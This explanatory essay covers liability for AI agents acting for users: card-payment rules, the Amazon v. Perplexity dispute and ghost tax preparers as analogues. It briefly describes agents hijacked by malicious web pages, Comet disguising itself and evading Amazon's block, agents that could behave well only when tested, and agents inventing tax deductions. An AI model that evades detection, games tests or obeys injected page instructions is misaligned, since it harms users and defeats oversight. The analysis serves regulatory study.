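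Next he could turn to his bank. If he paid by debit card, the payment falls under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts. It limits a consumer's losses from an *unauthorised* transfer, which is one that somebody else makes without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to make transfers. In the official commentary's example, a consumer is fully liable for transfers by a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

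Because an AI agent is not a person, a bank has two ways to refuse to refund a customer for a $210 payment the agent made. It can treat the agent as a tool and say the customer made the payment himself. Or it can treat the company that deployed the agent as having made the payment, and refuse because the customer gave that company access.

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which caps a cardholder's losses from unauthorised use at $50. A use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. *Apparent authority* exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may use the card. He saved the card in his browser and let the agent use his account, and the order went to his home. The shop could not have known about the $40 limit. The commentary on this regulation, too,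 makes a cardholder liable when someone he lent the card to overspends, so he again owes $210.

The table compares his case with three others that look similar on a bank statement.

| What happened | Debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card and spends $210, and he reports it within two business days | He loses at most $50 | He loses at most $50 |
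| His agent orders the wrong filters for $210 | He loses $210 | He loses $210 |
| The agent orders again after he tells the bank it may no longer pay | The bank bears most or all of the second $210 | The bank bears the second $210 |
| The agent orders the right filter, but the shop sends the wrong one | He depends on the shop or the card network's rules | He can dispute the charge as a billing error |

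Card networks and banks often waive the $50 as well, but that promise also covers only unauthorised use. In practice his best remedy is the shop's returns policy. If the shop takes the filters back, he loses only the postage.

A signed mandate could improve the user's position under Regulation Z. A shop that had received a mandate with a $40 limit could hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent had authority to spend $210. The argument is weaker for a debit card, because Regulation E depends on whether the user gave the agent access, not on what the shop believed. The user could argue that the mandate gave the bank advance notice of the limit, but a court would have to stretch the rule's meaning to agree.

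A hijacked agent is different from a mistaken one. If a malicious web page tricked the agent into paying a criminal, the man would have a good case that the payment was unauthorised, since the commentary on Regulation E protects consumers when a thief gains access to their account by fraud. The bank would see the same saved card and the same browser in either case, so he would need the deployer's log to show whether the agent had been hijacked or had made a mistake.

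### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The best-known dispute over an undeclared shopping agent is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for the user. When someone asks it to find a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon, and it stores the user's password on the user's computer.

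Amazon's complaint goes back to November 2024, before Comet existed. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, describes an earlier Perplexity feature that placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts run by Perplexity. Customers risked difficulties with returns because the orders were in Perplexity's accounts. Perplexity agreed to stop.

In August 2025 Amazon found the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shopping in customers' accounts while presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. According to Amazon's letter, Perplexity released a version that got round the block within 24 hours. Amazon said that the agent might miss the best price or delivery option and that the disguise interfered with its security work. It also cited reports that attackers could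 hijack Comet to steal data.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied in a blog post, quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), that Amazon was trying to stop people from using their own assistants because it would rather show them ads and sponsored results.

The courts have disagreed on who was using Amazon's website:

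- On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts. She found strong evidence that it entered "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports.
- The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).
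- On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant is a tool and that the person gaining access is the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the result depended on Comet's design, in which Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.
- On 10 September the court turned down another attempt by Amazon to block the agent, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

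Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling rested on how Comet's parts communicate, so an error in the account of that communication could matter a great deal.

The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under tort law or whether an agent must identify itself. They also said that Amazon could still restrict access through its terms of service for users.

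That last point leaves the customer exposed. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman asks what happens to Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not responsible. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon had already suspended some customers' accounts before changing its mind. If the man had bought his filters through an agent like Comet, he could owe the shop $210 and lose his account, while the deployer could have a defence against the shop and rely on a disclaimer if he made a claim.

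### Identification as a way to shut out rivals

Perplexity had a commercial reason not to declare its Comet agent, because Amazon could have blocked the agent once it was identified. Amazon wanted Comet to send a user-agent string, a short label that identifies the visiting software to a website. In the letter demanding identification, Amazon also told Perplexity to respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store.

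Amazon competes with the agents it wants to identify. It has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and has tested a "Buy For Me" feature that purchases goods from other companies' websites. In August 2025 it told bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay away, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. It used a file called robots.txt, which lists bots by name and excludes only those that identify themselves and comply.

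In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, filed in support of Perplexity for several digital rights and technology groups, McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) argue that shutting out AI agents costs consumers money. Perplexity's Comet can compare prices across sites, which Amazon's Rufus does not do. They cite an estimate that airlines cost US travellers $7.3 billion a year by trying to undermine fare comparison services. They also warn that if websites can forbid any tool that changes how people browse, they could forbid screen readers and password managers. A rule on AI agents would therefore need to define them in a way that leaves out such tools.

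This objection is strong against a rule that only requires identification, because such a rule would give Amazon an easy and permanent way to keep out every competitor that obeys the law.

Staying undeclared is poor protection, though. Amazon detected Comet even though it carried no label, and in September 2026 it blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, which Amazon says does not identify itself either. An undeclared agent can stay on a platform only as long as its developer can keep evading detection and blocking, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up can. Secrecy also hurts customers, because a shop that can't tell an agent's mistake from a buyer's change of heart has less reason to be generous about refunds.

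Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents* suggests that agents could gain access more easily by disclosing that they are agents. A platform that knows it is dealing with an agent can pass its terms to the human user, and may be more willing to admit agents that keep logs and can show consent. That may be true of a hotel or an airline that wants the sale, but Amazon's treatment of named bots suggests that disclosure is less likely to help when the platform has a rival product.

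A better reply is that the rule could keep the identifier but prevent shops from using it to refuse a particular company's agents. A shop could confirm that an agent is registered without learning which company runs it. This is technically plausible, because AP2's mandates already let the holder withhold some details. The registry or card network would release the company's name if a customer or shop complained. Shops would be somewhat less able to watch for a badly behaved agent, and they would want a quick way to get the company's name when an agent was causing damage.

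Amazon could still refuse all registered agents. To prevent that, the rule would have to limit the grounds for refusal, for example to security problems, fraud or excessive traffic, and require the platform to apply the same standard to its own agent. Amazon has a fair point that food delivery apps need the cooperation of the restaurants they take orders from, and a small shop may have good reasons for not wanting agents at all, so the duty to admit them should probably apply only to very large platforms. Without such a duty, companies like Perplexity will probably keep their agents undeclared.

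### From the shop to the tax office

The open mandate would work well for tax returns if users set specific limits. If the illustrator had signed one that allowed no home office deduction, the filing website could have automatically rejected the $4,200 studio deduction. But few people would think to set that limit in advance. A short list of questions about common deductions, answered before the agent starts, might prompt them to do so.

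Before accepting a return, the IRS or the filing website could send back a signed summary of the return's main figures, much as the shop signs its terms, and the agent's approval would have to include that summary. The IRS could also look for agents whose deductions it disallows unusually often, as the networks do by counting disputes.

A tax office is less likely than Amazon to exclude agents in order to protect a rival product, but its refusal would do more harm, because the illustrator has to file with the IRS, while the man can buy his filter elsewhere. An agency that requires agents to identify themselves should have to accept their filings on the same terms as anyone else's.

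The card system's way of sharing losses is much harder to copy for taxes and benefits. A shop can resell six returned filters and spread the cost of returns over all its customers. The illustrator still owes her missing tax, and the woman who received too much rent support has probably spent the money. If the overpayment was $300 a month, she owes $2,400 after eight months, and there is no merchant or bank to refund her.

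The benefit office can't reverse a charge against the deployer, because the deployer never received the $2,400. It could recover part of the loss only if a rule allowed it to, and it would have to discover the error first. The man knew about the error in his case when the box arrived, but a false statement on a form can go unnoticed for years.

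## How preparers evade identification and how they are caught

Some paid preparers rely on that delay. They leave their names off returns, so that when the IRS finds a false statement, it writes only to the client. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Grave Error* says these "ghost" preparers may lack a PTIN or may want to avoid answering for false returns. Some probably also want to hide their own income, since the number of returns a preparer signs gives the IRS a rough idea of how much they earned. According to the IRS's *Ghost Preparer Treatment* (2022), a chapter of the agency's staff manual, analysts check whether a suspected ghost has reported enough income for the number of returns they prepared.

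### Leaving the preparer section blank

The bookkeeper who charged the illustrator $200 could stay out of the IRS's records by printing her return and telling her to sign and mail it. Preparers who do this, known as ghosts, often inflate the refund first, according to *Beware of “Ghost” Tax Return Preparers*, a notice from TSCPA, a society of accountants. The IRS receives her signature, an empty preparer section and perhaps a bank account number for the refund. The illustrator has better evidence of his role, such as his text messages and the name of the friend who recommended him, though she has less if he took cash and gave no receipt.

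A preparer can also file electronically as though the client had prepared the return herself. The IRS's complaints page, *Tax return preparer misconduct*, mentions preparers who make clients' returns look self-prepared or who file them through Free File, a service for taxpayers. Electronic filing leaves more evidence than paper because the return records the software, the internet address and the time of filing. If a preparer files for 200 clients from his home, the returns of 200 unrelated people show the same internet address. If he also sends refunds to his own bank account, the returns share an account number too.

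Some ghost preparers work openly. Taxgirl's *Black Market Tax Preparers Continue To Defy IRS*, a 2013 post on a tax lawyer's blog, describes businesses that rent a shop in a busy area for the filing season and find clients by word of mouth. They often set the fee by the size of the refund, which rewards them for cheating. By the time an audit begins, the preparer has stopped returning calls. The clients are the IRS's best witnesses, but they often never mention the preparer because they fear making their own position worse.

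### Using someone else's number

The IRS's definition of a ghost preparer includes paid preparers who leave the PTIN field blank and those who enter a made-up PTIN, another preparer's PTIN or some other number, such as their Social Security number. Using another preparer's PTIN conceals the preparer better than leaving the field blank, because the return looks complete. But each such return adds to the total in the real owner's online account, where the owner can notice it.

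TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Lacks a Coordinated Strategy* (2018), an audit of how the IRS deals with bad preparers, searched the agency's preparer database for signs of shared or stolen identifiers. In 2016, more than 3,800 preparers had clients spread across distant states, which could mean several people were sharing a PTIN. More than 1,300 filed under several employer numbers, which could mean someone had stolen the preparer's identity. Neither pattern proves misuse. An honest preparer may, for example, keep clients who move away.

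An EFIN is probably worth more to a thief than a PTIN, because it lets a firm send returns to the IRS in bulk. TIGTA counts renting, leasing or buying an EFIN as misuse, as well as transferring one when a business changes owners. In April 2026 the IRS (2026) reminded companies that transmit returns to confirm that each EFIN is active and belongs to the firm using it. A transmitter that fails to check could lose its own ability to transmit. It seems sensible to give transmitters this duty, because a transmitter has far more to lose than one dishonest preparer.

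A dishonest firm may not need to steal an EFIN if it can obtain one by applying. TIGTA's May 2026 report on e-file providers is easy to misquote on this point, because the number 138 appears in it with two meanings:

- TIGTA drew a random sample of 138 Responsible Officials from applications that the IRS had accepted between January 2022 and March 2025. Fourteen had problems that the IRS had not dealt with. Eight had unfiled returns or unpaid tax, five had gaps in their criminal checks, and one had unverified citizenship.
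- Separately, the IRS had accepted 138 people whose records showed a citizenship status that made them ineligible. TIGTA first found 181 such applications, but 43 applicants had sent in documents proving that they qualified. The IRS blamed programming errors.

From the random sample, TIGTA estimated that about 9,700 officials (range 5,387 to 15,648) had unaddressed problems. The IRS also told TIGTA that it had no fingerprint images for about 94,000 participants. These findings show that an office can require background checks without carrying them out, but they don't show that these people filed false returns.

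According to the same report, companies that only develop software are exempt from suitability checks, and so are non-profit applicants. The checks might therefore not apply to an AI company that wrote filing software but left transmission to another firm, or to the charity behind the rent-support tool.

Criminals can also exploit the help the IRS offers to tax professionals. TIGTA (2024) investigated a fraud involving the telephone line for tax practitioners, but redacted the method. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the fraudsters filed 4,828 returns claiming nearly $462 million. The IRS stopped 4,254 of them, but it did not put an adequate identity check on the line until the last days of the scheme. An agency that runs a help desk for registered AI companies would need such a check from the start.

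### A signature from someone who did not do the work

When the IRS was planning to test preparers, it first proposed to cover only those who sign returns. The Progressive Accountant's *Taxpayer Advocate Wants Nonsigning Preparers Regulated* reports that Nina Olson, then the National Taxpayer Advocate, objected that a business could employ one qualified signer and any number of unqualified people to meet clients and prepare returns. The signer could not review those returns properly, because much of their accuracy depends on the client interview, which the signer had not attended.

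The IRS then proposed to extend the PTIN requirement to preparers who don't sign, as The Tax Adviser's *National Taxpayer Advocate’s Report Notes Serious Problems* (2010) explains. This would put the colleague who did the interview on a register, but the return would still show only the signer's number.

An unusually large number of returns under one PTIN can indicate a nominal signer, someone who signs returns that other people prepared. TIGTA found more than 7,000 preparers who each filed over 1,000 individual returns in 2016, and noted that several people might be using one PTIN. A preparer who completes 1,000 returns in 50 eight-hour days spends an average of 24 minutes on each. That is possible for simple returns with good staff, so a high count gives the IRS reason to investigate but isn't enough to justify a penalty.

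### Why nobody can count the ghosts

The IRS cannot determine how many ghost preparers there are, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Return Preparer Oversight* (2023). If a preparer never signs, the agency cannot easily tell from the return that there was one. IRS officials told GAO that their figure of 85 million returns by paid preparers in fiscal year 2024 leaves out returns by ghost preparers. Those that look self-prepared are presumably counted as self-prepared, which makes comparisons between self-prepared and paid-preparer returns less accurate.

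Several published figures that seem to count ghost preparers measure something narrower. In July 2011 the IRS (2011) began writing to about 100,000 preparers who had broken the new PTIN rules. Taxgirl took this as an estimate of unlisted preparers, about one in eight, but the IRS could write to them only because they had put an outdated PTIN or a Social Security number on their returns. The release suggests that many had not heard about the change.

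TIGTA's audit found a similar figure for 2016, 72,590 "ghost preparers" who filed at least 2.77 million returns. They had inactive PTINs, so the IRS could identify them, and some had probably just forgotten to renew. Neither total includes bookkeepers who leave the preparer box empty.

An office that registers AI agents would have the same difficulty. It could count registered agents and those with expired credentials, but a fall in either number might mean that companies had stopped declaring their agents.

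### From a complaint to a case

Most ghost cases begin with a complaint or a list of suspicious returns compiled by IRS researchers. An analyst identifies the preparer and checks that no other part of the IRS is already investigating. The tools listed in the manual include a commercial database of personal records and a "link analysis tool", which maps connections between records. In the bookkeeper's case, the tool might connect returns that share an internet address, a bank account or a phone number. The analyst may also speak to clients.

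A shared device or location can mislead an analyst who is looking for a preparer. Five relatives may file from the same laptop, and dozens of strangers may file from the same public library. The analyst therefore needs other evidence, such as a client who confirms paying a fee.

If the evidence holds up, the analyst can write to or phone the preparer, or refer the case to examiners or criminal investigators. After a letter, the analyst generally checks again in about 60 days. Before referring a case to examiners for the missing-number penalty alone, the IRS sends a final letter and allows 14 days for a reply. The case goes no further if the preparer complies at once, for example by renewing an expired PTIN. This is fair to someone who forgot to renew, but it also means that a deliberate ghost preparer who is caught may pay only the $18.75 fee.

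Complaints lead to few cases. TIGTA reported about 10,000 complaints a year in the mid-2010s. The Taxpayer Advocate Service counted 1,609 at the IRS's Return Preparer Office in 2022, and the office referred 239 of them for further action. Other IRS offices also receive complaints. A client who got a larger refund than expected has little reason to complain until the IRS asks for it back, and the agency generally can't act on misconduct more than three years old.

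Undercover visits do not depend on unhappy clients. GAO's investigators posed as customers at commercial tax preparers in 2006 and 2014 and found that missing signatures and PTINs were among the common errors. Such visits catch a ghost preparer in the act and provide a witness who will testify, but they are slow, and GAO made only 19 in 2014.

### Letters to clients

For the 2025 filing season, the IRS (2025) announced letters to taxpayers whose returns appeared to come from a paid preparer who had not signed or entered a PTIN. The letters were meant to warn taxpayers about these ghost preparers and help the agency identify them. The announcement gives no number of letters. The figure of 10,000 in some accounts may come from an earlier campaign. In January 2010, the IRS sent more than 10,000 letters to preparers, rather than their clients, reminding them to prepare accurate returns, according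 to its *Tax Filing Season 2010* (2010). That December, the IRS (2010) announced another 10,000 letters to preparers, to be followed by about 2,500 visits. It had also announced letters to preparers' clients in 2011.

The current versions are Letter 4733 and Letter 6623. A client who paid a preparer should report the preparer's name and contact details, where they did the work, how the client found them, what they charged and whether the refund went to the client's own account. A client who paid nobody can keep the letter and do nothing.

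The answers to these questions can identify who prepared a return that the preparer did not sign. But a client who knew that the deductions were false can also stay silent, and the IRS will find it hard to tell that client from an honest one who does not answer. If the preparer did not sign, victims who want the IRS to correct their accounts must provide evidence that the person was in the tax business and dealt with them over that return. A victim who paid cash in a rented shop may have no evidence of either.

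### What a missing name costs

Suppose a ghost preparer charges 500 clients $300 each, for an income of $150,000. The penalty for not signing is $65 a return, so he reaches the annual cap of $32,500 at 500 returns. Omitting his identification number carries a separate penalty with the same cap, so he owes at most $65,000 for both. Even if the IRS catches him every year and collects the full amount, he keeps $85,000 before expenses. If he also fails to give clients copies of their returns, he owes another $32,500 and keeps $52,500. With 1,000 clients, he would earn $300,000 and owe the same penalties.

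In practice the IRS collects little of what it charges preparers in penalties. TIGTA found that from 2012 to 2015 the IRS collected $46.3 million, or 15%, of the $317.2 million in penalties it had imposed on individual preparers. The rate for ghost preparers was 8% in fiscal year 2016. The Taxpayer Advocate Service later reported that, by January 2023, the IRS had imposed only 352 preparer penalties of all kinds for tax year 2020, worth almost $25 million, and had collected 8% of that amount.

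The penalties for false returns are much larger, starting at $5,000 per return for wilful or reckless conduct, with no annual cap. The table applies the past collection rates to the ghost with 500 clients. Its second row uses 59 returns because that was the average number of clients' returns in the IRS's focused examinations of preparers in 2016.

| What the IRS penalises | Penalty | Collected at past rates |
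|---|---|---|
| No signature or PTIN on 500 returns | $65,000 | $5,200 (8%) |
| Wilful errors on 59 returns | $295,000 | $44,250 (15%) |
| Wilful errors on all 500 returns | $2.5 million | $375,000 (15%) |

The ghost preparer would lose more than they earned only in the last row, which is the least realistic because examiners would have to prove wilful or reckless conduct on all 500 returns. Actual penalties under this provision averaged $51,780 per preparer in 2016. The rates are also averages, and the IRS may collect a smaller share of a very large debt.

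Few ghost preparers are penalized. The IRS office that investigates them referred 73 cases to examiners in fiscal year 2016 and identified 4,200 new leads in the following three months. Examiners were reluctant to take cases in which the only violation was a missing preparer number, because the penalty was so small. The low penalty therefore weakens deterrence both by giving ghost preparers less to fear and by making examiners less likely to open a case.

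TIGTA calculated that the IRS could have imposed $122.7 million in penalties on the preparers with inactive PTINs in 2016, when the penalty was $50 and TIGTA applied a cap of $25,000. The IRS replied that the work would take 325,688 hours, and that the same hours spent on ordinary tax cases would produce assessments of $294.7 million. At 4.5 hours per preparer, the work would yield about $370 an hour in penalties, compared with $900 an hour in assessments from ordinary cases. This difference is a serious objection to pursuing every preparer.

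The objection is much weaker for the biggest filers. Of the 72,590 preparers, 892 had each filed 500 or more returns, enough to reach the cap, for a combined penalty of $22.3 million. At 4.5 hours each, those cases would take about 4,000 hours and produce more than $5,500 an hour in penalties assessed, though not necessarily collected. A pilot project supports this approach. In its third phase, examiners penalised 29 preparers a total of $725,850, or about $25,000 each.

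Tougher penalties for expired PTINs could backfire, though. The Taxpayer Advocate Service suggests that the IRS consider automatic penalties for invalid PTINs, but acknowledges that some preparers might then stop entering a number. The IRS can at least find a preparer who enters an expired PTIN. Unlike the $65 penalty, a rule for AI agents could charge much more for a missing identifier than for an expired one.

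### Prison and bans

A ghost preparer can treat a capped penalty as a business expense but can't treat a prison sentence that way. In fiscal year 2016 the IRS completed 248 criminal investigations of preparers and obtained 204 indictments, and those convicted of fraud were sentenced to an average of 22 months. Its civil examiners set up only 140 focused examinations of preparers that year. TIGTA found it surprising that there were fewer civil examinations than criminal investigations, since a civil penalty requires less proof and the examination division had about three times as many staff as the criminal division.

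The IRS traced electronic returns to a Missouri preparer named Brooks even though he left his signature off them, but an indictment didn't stop his fraud. When agents interviewed him in September 2012 about false claims on his clients' returns, he said he prepared 300 to 600 returns a year and admitted that he didn't sign the ones he filed electronically. IRS records attributed 600 to 800 electronic returns to him in each year from 2013 to 2016. According to the court opinion that TIGTA quotes, he went on preparing fraudulent returns after his indictment, while awaiting trial.

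In that case, the government had asked the court for an injunction, a court order to stop. A ghost who earns $150,000 a year would lose $750,000 in income if the ban worked for five years, far more than the penalties for a missing name. A preparer who ignores the ban also risks jail for contempt of court. But courts barred just 70 preparers in 2016, and a barred preparer who never signs returns can carry on unless the IRS detects the next unsigned one.

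Revoking a preparer's PTIN achieves even less. The IRS believes it can do so only if the preparer is in prison or under an injunction, and by May 2017 it had revoked 1,689 of more than 1.3 million PTINs. Revocation also doesn't stop a ghost preparer who already works without using a PTIN. Revoking an EFIN is more effective, but only against a firm that uses one.

In two other cases, investigators could prove what happened inside a business because employees had seen it. At Flash Tax in Alabama, three co-defendants pleaded guilty and testified against James Moss. One described training sessions in Moss's living room, where he taught staff to raise refunds by "working the numbers out". In Florida, a man named Aikens gave his preparers a chart of the incomes that would bring the largest Earned Income Tax Credit and told them to adjust clients' incomes to fit.

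These investigations need staff, and TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) describes a 25% cut in the IRS workforce. A plan to coordinate work on preparers across the agency had stalled by 2022, and in June 2025 officials told GAO that they could not carry it out during the staff cuts and reorganisation. The IRS was still publishing warnings in spring 2026. *Be informed, not fooled by ghost preparers and tax credit scams* describes a preparer who refuses to sign as "a major red flag". That helps clients who don't yet realise the preparer is dishonest, but it doesn't help the IRS when a client wants a false refund.

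### How AI agents could evade a signatory rule

Each of these ways of evading the rule has a counterpart for AI agents. The rule assumed in the table requires the deployer to attach an identifier and take responsibility for the filing.

| Human preparer | AI agent | Where to look for a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Files as if the client had done it | Works in the user's own session and declares nothing | The provider's logs, and errors that recur across returns |
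| Borrows or steals a PTIN or EFIN | Uses another company's identifier or stolen key | The real holder's count of filings |
| Has a nominal signer | Has a person who approves returns without reading them | The number of approvals and the time spent on each |
| Disappears after filing season | Runs from a country where the regulator has no power | Payment records and the user's account |

In some respects, an undeclared agent should be easier to catch than a human ghost preparer. The human keeps as few records as possible, but an agent running on a company's servers normally leaves a log of what it read and typed. If most agents depend on a handful of large model providers, investigators have only a few companies to ask and can use a planted signal to find the session. Agents also tend to repeat themselves, while a human may vary the invented expenses from client to client.

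Undercover testing would also be far cheaper. A regulator could open accounts with a deployer, upload the illustrator's folder, and check whether the agent invented a studio and whether the finished return declared the agent. It could repeat the test a thousand times in the week after each update, using test returns that never reach the IRS. The accounts would have to look like those of normal customers, because a deployer that recognised the tests could make its agent behave well only during them.

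Prosecutors would have no employees like those at Flash Tax to describe what the agent did, though engineers could testify about how they built it. The deployer's written instructions might serve as evidence instead. An instruction to maximise refunds whatever the documents show would be much like Aikens's chart.

A large deployer also has assets, customers and a reputation, so the IRS should be able to collect a penalty from it more easily than from a man with a rented shop. But the size of the penalty would need to change. With an annual cap of $32,500, a company that left its identifier off 5,000 returns would pay $6.50 for each, and one that left it off 500,000 would pay less than seven cents. A rule for agents should either have no annual cap or have one that rises with the number of filings. It should also let the regulator suspend the company's right to file, which would threaten its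 whole tax business.

Letters to users would need different questions. If the illustrator received Letter 4733, she might reasonably think she had not paid a tax preparer, since she pays $20 a month for a general assistant. Following the instructions, she would then do nothing. The IRS would have to ask whether any software chose the figures or operated the website, and which company supplied it. Many users would probably answer honestly, because they would not know the company had broken a rule.

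Detection is hardest when the illustrator runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, because there is no provider's log to search and no paid helper to find. A filing website might notice a form completed in 40 seconds, but an agent can type slowly. Even a successful investigation would lead only to the illustrator, whose name the IRS already has. The IRS can only check the figures against other records and audit some of the returns, as it does with any self-prepared return.

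A provider abroad has logs but may refuse to hand them over, and the regulator can't easily fine it or send anyone to prison. The regulator might pressure the companies that process its payments, or require filing websites to block any of its agents they can recognise. Both measures would work better against a paid service with a known name than against a free one that works through the user's own browser.

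Nominal signers may become the most common problem among companies that want to look compliant. An undeclared agent is a clear violation once someone finds it, but a company with a hired reviewer can point to a real name and a valid PTIN on every return. The deployer's review records would then be the best way to tell whether the reviewer worked quickly or never opened the file.

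## Whether identification reduces errors and fraud

Identifiers cost companies money and take some privacy from honest users, so a rule requiring them should make filings more accurate or fraud easier to stop. The United States began a rough test of this in 2011, when it required every paid tax preparer to put a Preparer Tax Identification Number (PTIN) on the returns they prepared. That year, PTIN holders' returns contained fewer errors than other prepared returns, but most of the difference in simple errors probably came from how the preparers filed rather than from the PTIN.

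### What the IRS counted

The main evidence comes from *Return Preparer Industry Analysis*, in which three IRS researchers, Langetieg, Payne and Vigil, studied individual returns that the IRS processed from 2004 to 2013. They compared the accuracy of returns filed in 2011 using two checks that IRS computers run on every return. Ordinary audits would have given them more information about each return, but the IRS usually picks returns to audit because something looks wrong, so audited returns are not a representative sample.

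The first check finds *math errors*, which include wrong sums, figures miscopied between forms, and missing entries. The second finds *mismatches*, where a line on the return differs from what an employer, bank or other third party reported to the IRS. Many mismatches are false alarms. The IRS selects only about a quarter to a third of them for review and writes to taxpayers about even fewer.

Neither check would catch the illustrator's studio deduction. The $4,200 is in the right box, the sums are correct, and no one else reports her home expenses to the IRS. A preparer who made up deductions and added them correctly would do well on both checks, so the study is poor evidence about fraud, though it is good evidence about carelessness.

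### Fewer preparers, as many returns

After the requirement began, the number of preparers fell by a third in three years, while the number of prepared returns hardly moved.

| Year the IRS processed the returns | Preparers | Prepared returns | Average per preparer | Prepared returns as a share of all returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1.08 million | 80.8 million | 75 | 60.4% |
| 2010 | 0.98 million | 80.5 million | 82 | 58.5% |
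| 2011 | 0.82 million | 80.9 million | 99 | 57.8% |
| 2013 | 0.66 million | 81.0 million | 122 | 57.2% |

Part of the one-third fall in the number of preparers reflects more accurate counting rather than preparers going out of business. Before 2011, a preparer who used more than one kind of number could be counted twice. Langetieg and colleagues matched up the personal numbers, but they couldn't always tell which person was using a firm's number. Under the new rules, supervised staff were also supposed to let their supervisor sign, so some preparers left the count but kept their jobs. The total had already fallen by 20% between 2004 and 2010.

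Most of the missing preparers did very little business. Those who prepared one to four returns a year accounted for about 247,000 of the total fall of 320,000 between 2010 and 2013, and most of them prepared a single return. Some had probably never charged for it. The researchers think that people who helped relatives or friends may have been signing the returns and entering their own Social Security numbers. If such a helper heard about the rule and stopped signing, the IRS's count of paid preparers fell by one and became more accurate. The count also fell by one if a paid preparer became a "ghost" by continuing to prepare returns for money without signing them.

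Many preparers were also slow to register. In 2011, 67% of the preparers who appeared on returns held a PTIN, rising to 82% by 2013. The IRS could therefore compare preparers who had a PTIN with those who did not.

### Why returns with a PTIN had fewer errors

In 2011, 1.2% of the returns by PTIN holders had a math error, against 4.1% of those by other preparers. The gap may reflect how each group filed rather than an effect of the rule, because preparers without a PTIN filed on paper much more often. Software does the sums, and the electronic filing system rejects a return with, say, an invalid Social Security number before the IRS accepts it.

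One can allow for this by estimating what each group's error rate would have been if both had the same mix of filing methods. The mix below is the one Langetieg and colleagues report for all preparers who entered some kind of identifying number.

| Filing method | Share of returns in the common mix | Math errors, PTIN holders | Math errors, other preparers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, filed electronically | 88.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
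| Software, filed on paper | 11.0% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| Filled in by hand | 0.7% | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Actual rate, all returns | | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| Rate with the common mix | | 1.2% | 1.8% |

For the preparers without a PTIN, the calculation is (0.883 × 0.9) + (0.110 × 7.2) + (0.007 × 26.1) = 0.795 + 0.792 + 0.183, or about 1.8%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to about 0.6, so filing method accounts for roughly four fifths of it.

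Some preparers entered no number but did sign the return, so they were not full ghost preparers. Their math error rate was 6.7%, more than five times the rate for PTIN holders. But they filed only 35% of their returns electronically, and with the common mix of electronic and paper returns, their rate would have been about 1.9%. After this adjustment, their rate was barely higher than that of preparers who entered the wrong kind of number.

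PTIN holders did better on mismatches, which appeared on 13.4% of their returns and 14.7% of other preparers' returns. Filing method explains little of this gap, since the rates among electronically filed returns alone were 13.3% and 14.7%. The gap grows when comparing returns with the same number of items to check. On returns with six or more, the rates were 22.5% and 25.2%. PTIN holders may have been slightly more thorough, or their clients may have kept their papers in better order. The researchers point out that avoiding a mismatch depends a good deal on the taxpayer, who has to keep the bank's form and give it to the preparer.

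### What else changed in 2011

The IRS began to enforce an electronic filing mandate in the same season. In 2011 it applied to preparers who expected to file at least 100 returns, and from 2012 it applied to those who expected to file at least 11. Langetieg and colleagues estimate that about 6 million more returns were filed electronically in the first season than the earlier trend would have produced, and that this prevented math errors on about 300,000 returns.

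They also estimate that work moved from small preparers to larger ones faster than before, which prevented another 60,000 or so math errors in the first season. The PTIN rule probably caused some of this shift, because registration is a bigger burden for someone with three clients than for someone with 300. But the mandate also encouraged the shift, and the study cannot separate the two effects. The shift prevented only about 15,000 mismatches a year, less than 0.08% of the total.

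Accuracy was improving before either rule. The math error rate on all individual returns, with or without a preparer, fell from 4.6% for tax year 2000 to 1.9% for 2009, as software and home internet access spread.

Careful preparers may also have registered first, since someone who reads IRS notices, applies on time and pays the fee probably checks their arithmetic. A PTIN would then indicate a careful preparer without having made anyone more careful. The IRS could still use that link by examining returns without a PTIN more closely, but the link would not show that requiring one prevents errors.

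Better planning could have avoided some of these problems. In *Tax Preparer Regulation*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, White (2011) said the IRS had started the programme before deciding how to measure its effect, because it wanted the benefits sooner. The IRS had no documented evaluation framework and risked not collecting the baseline data it would need. White also argued that any gain in accuracy would depend on how the IRS used the new requirements.

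### How ghosts improve the statistics

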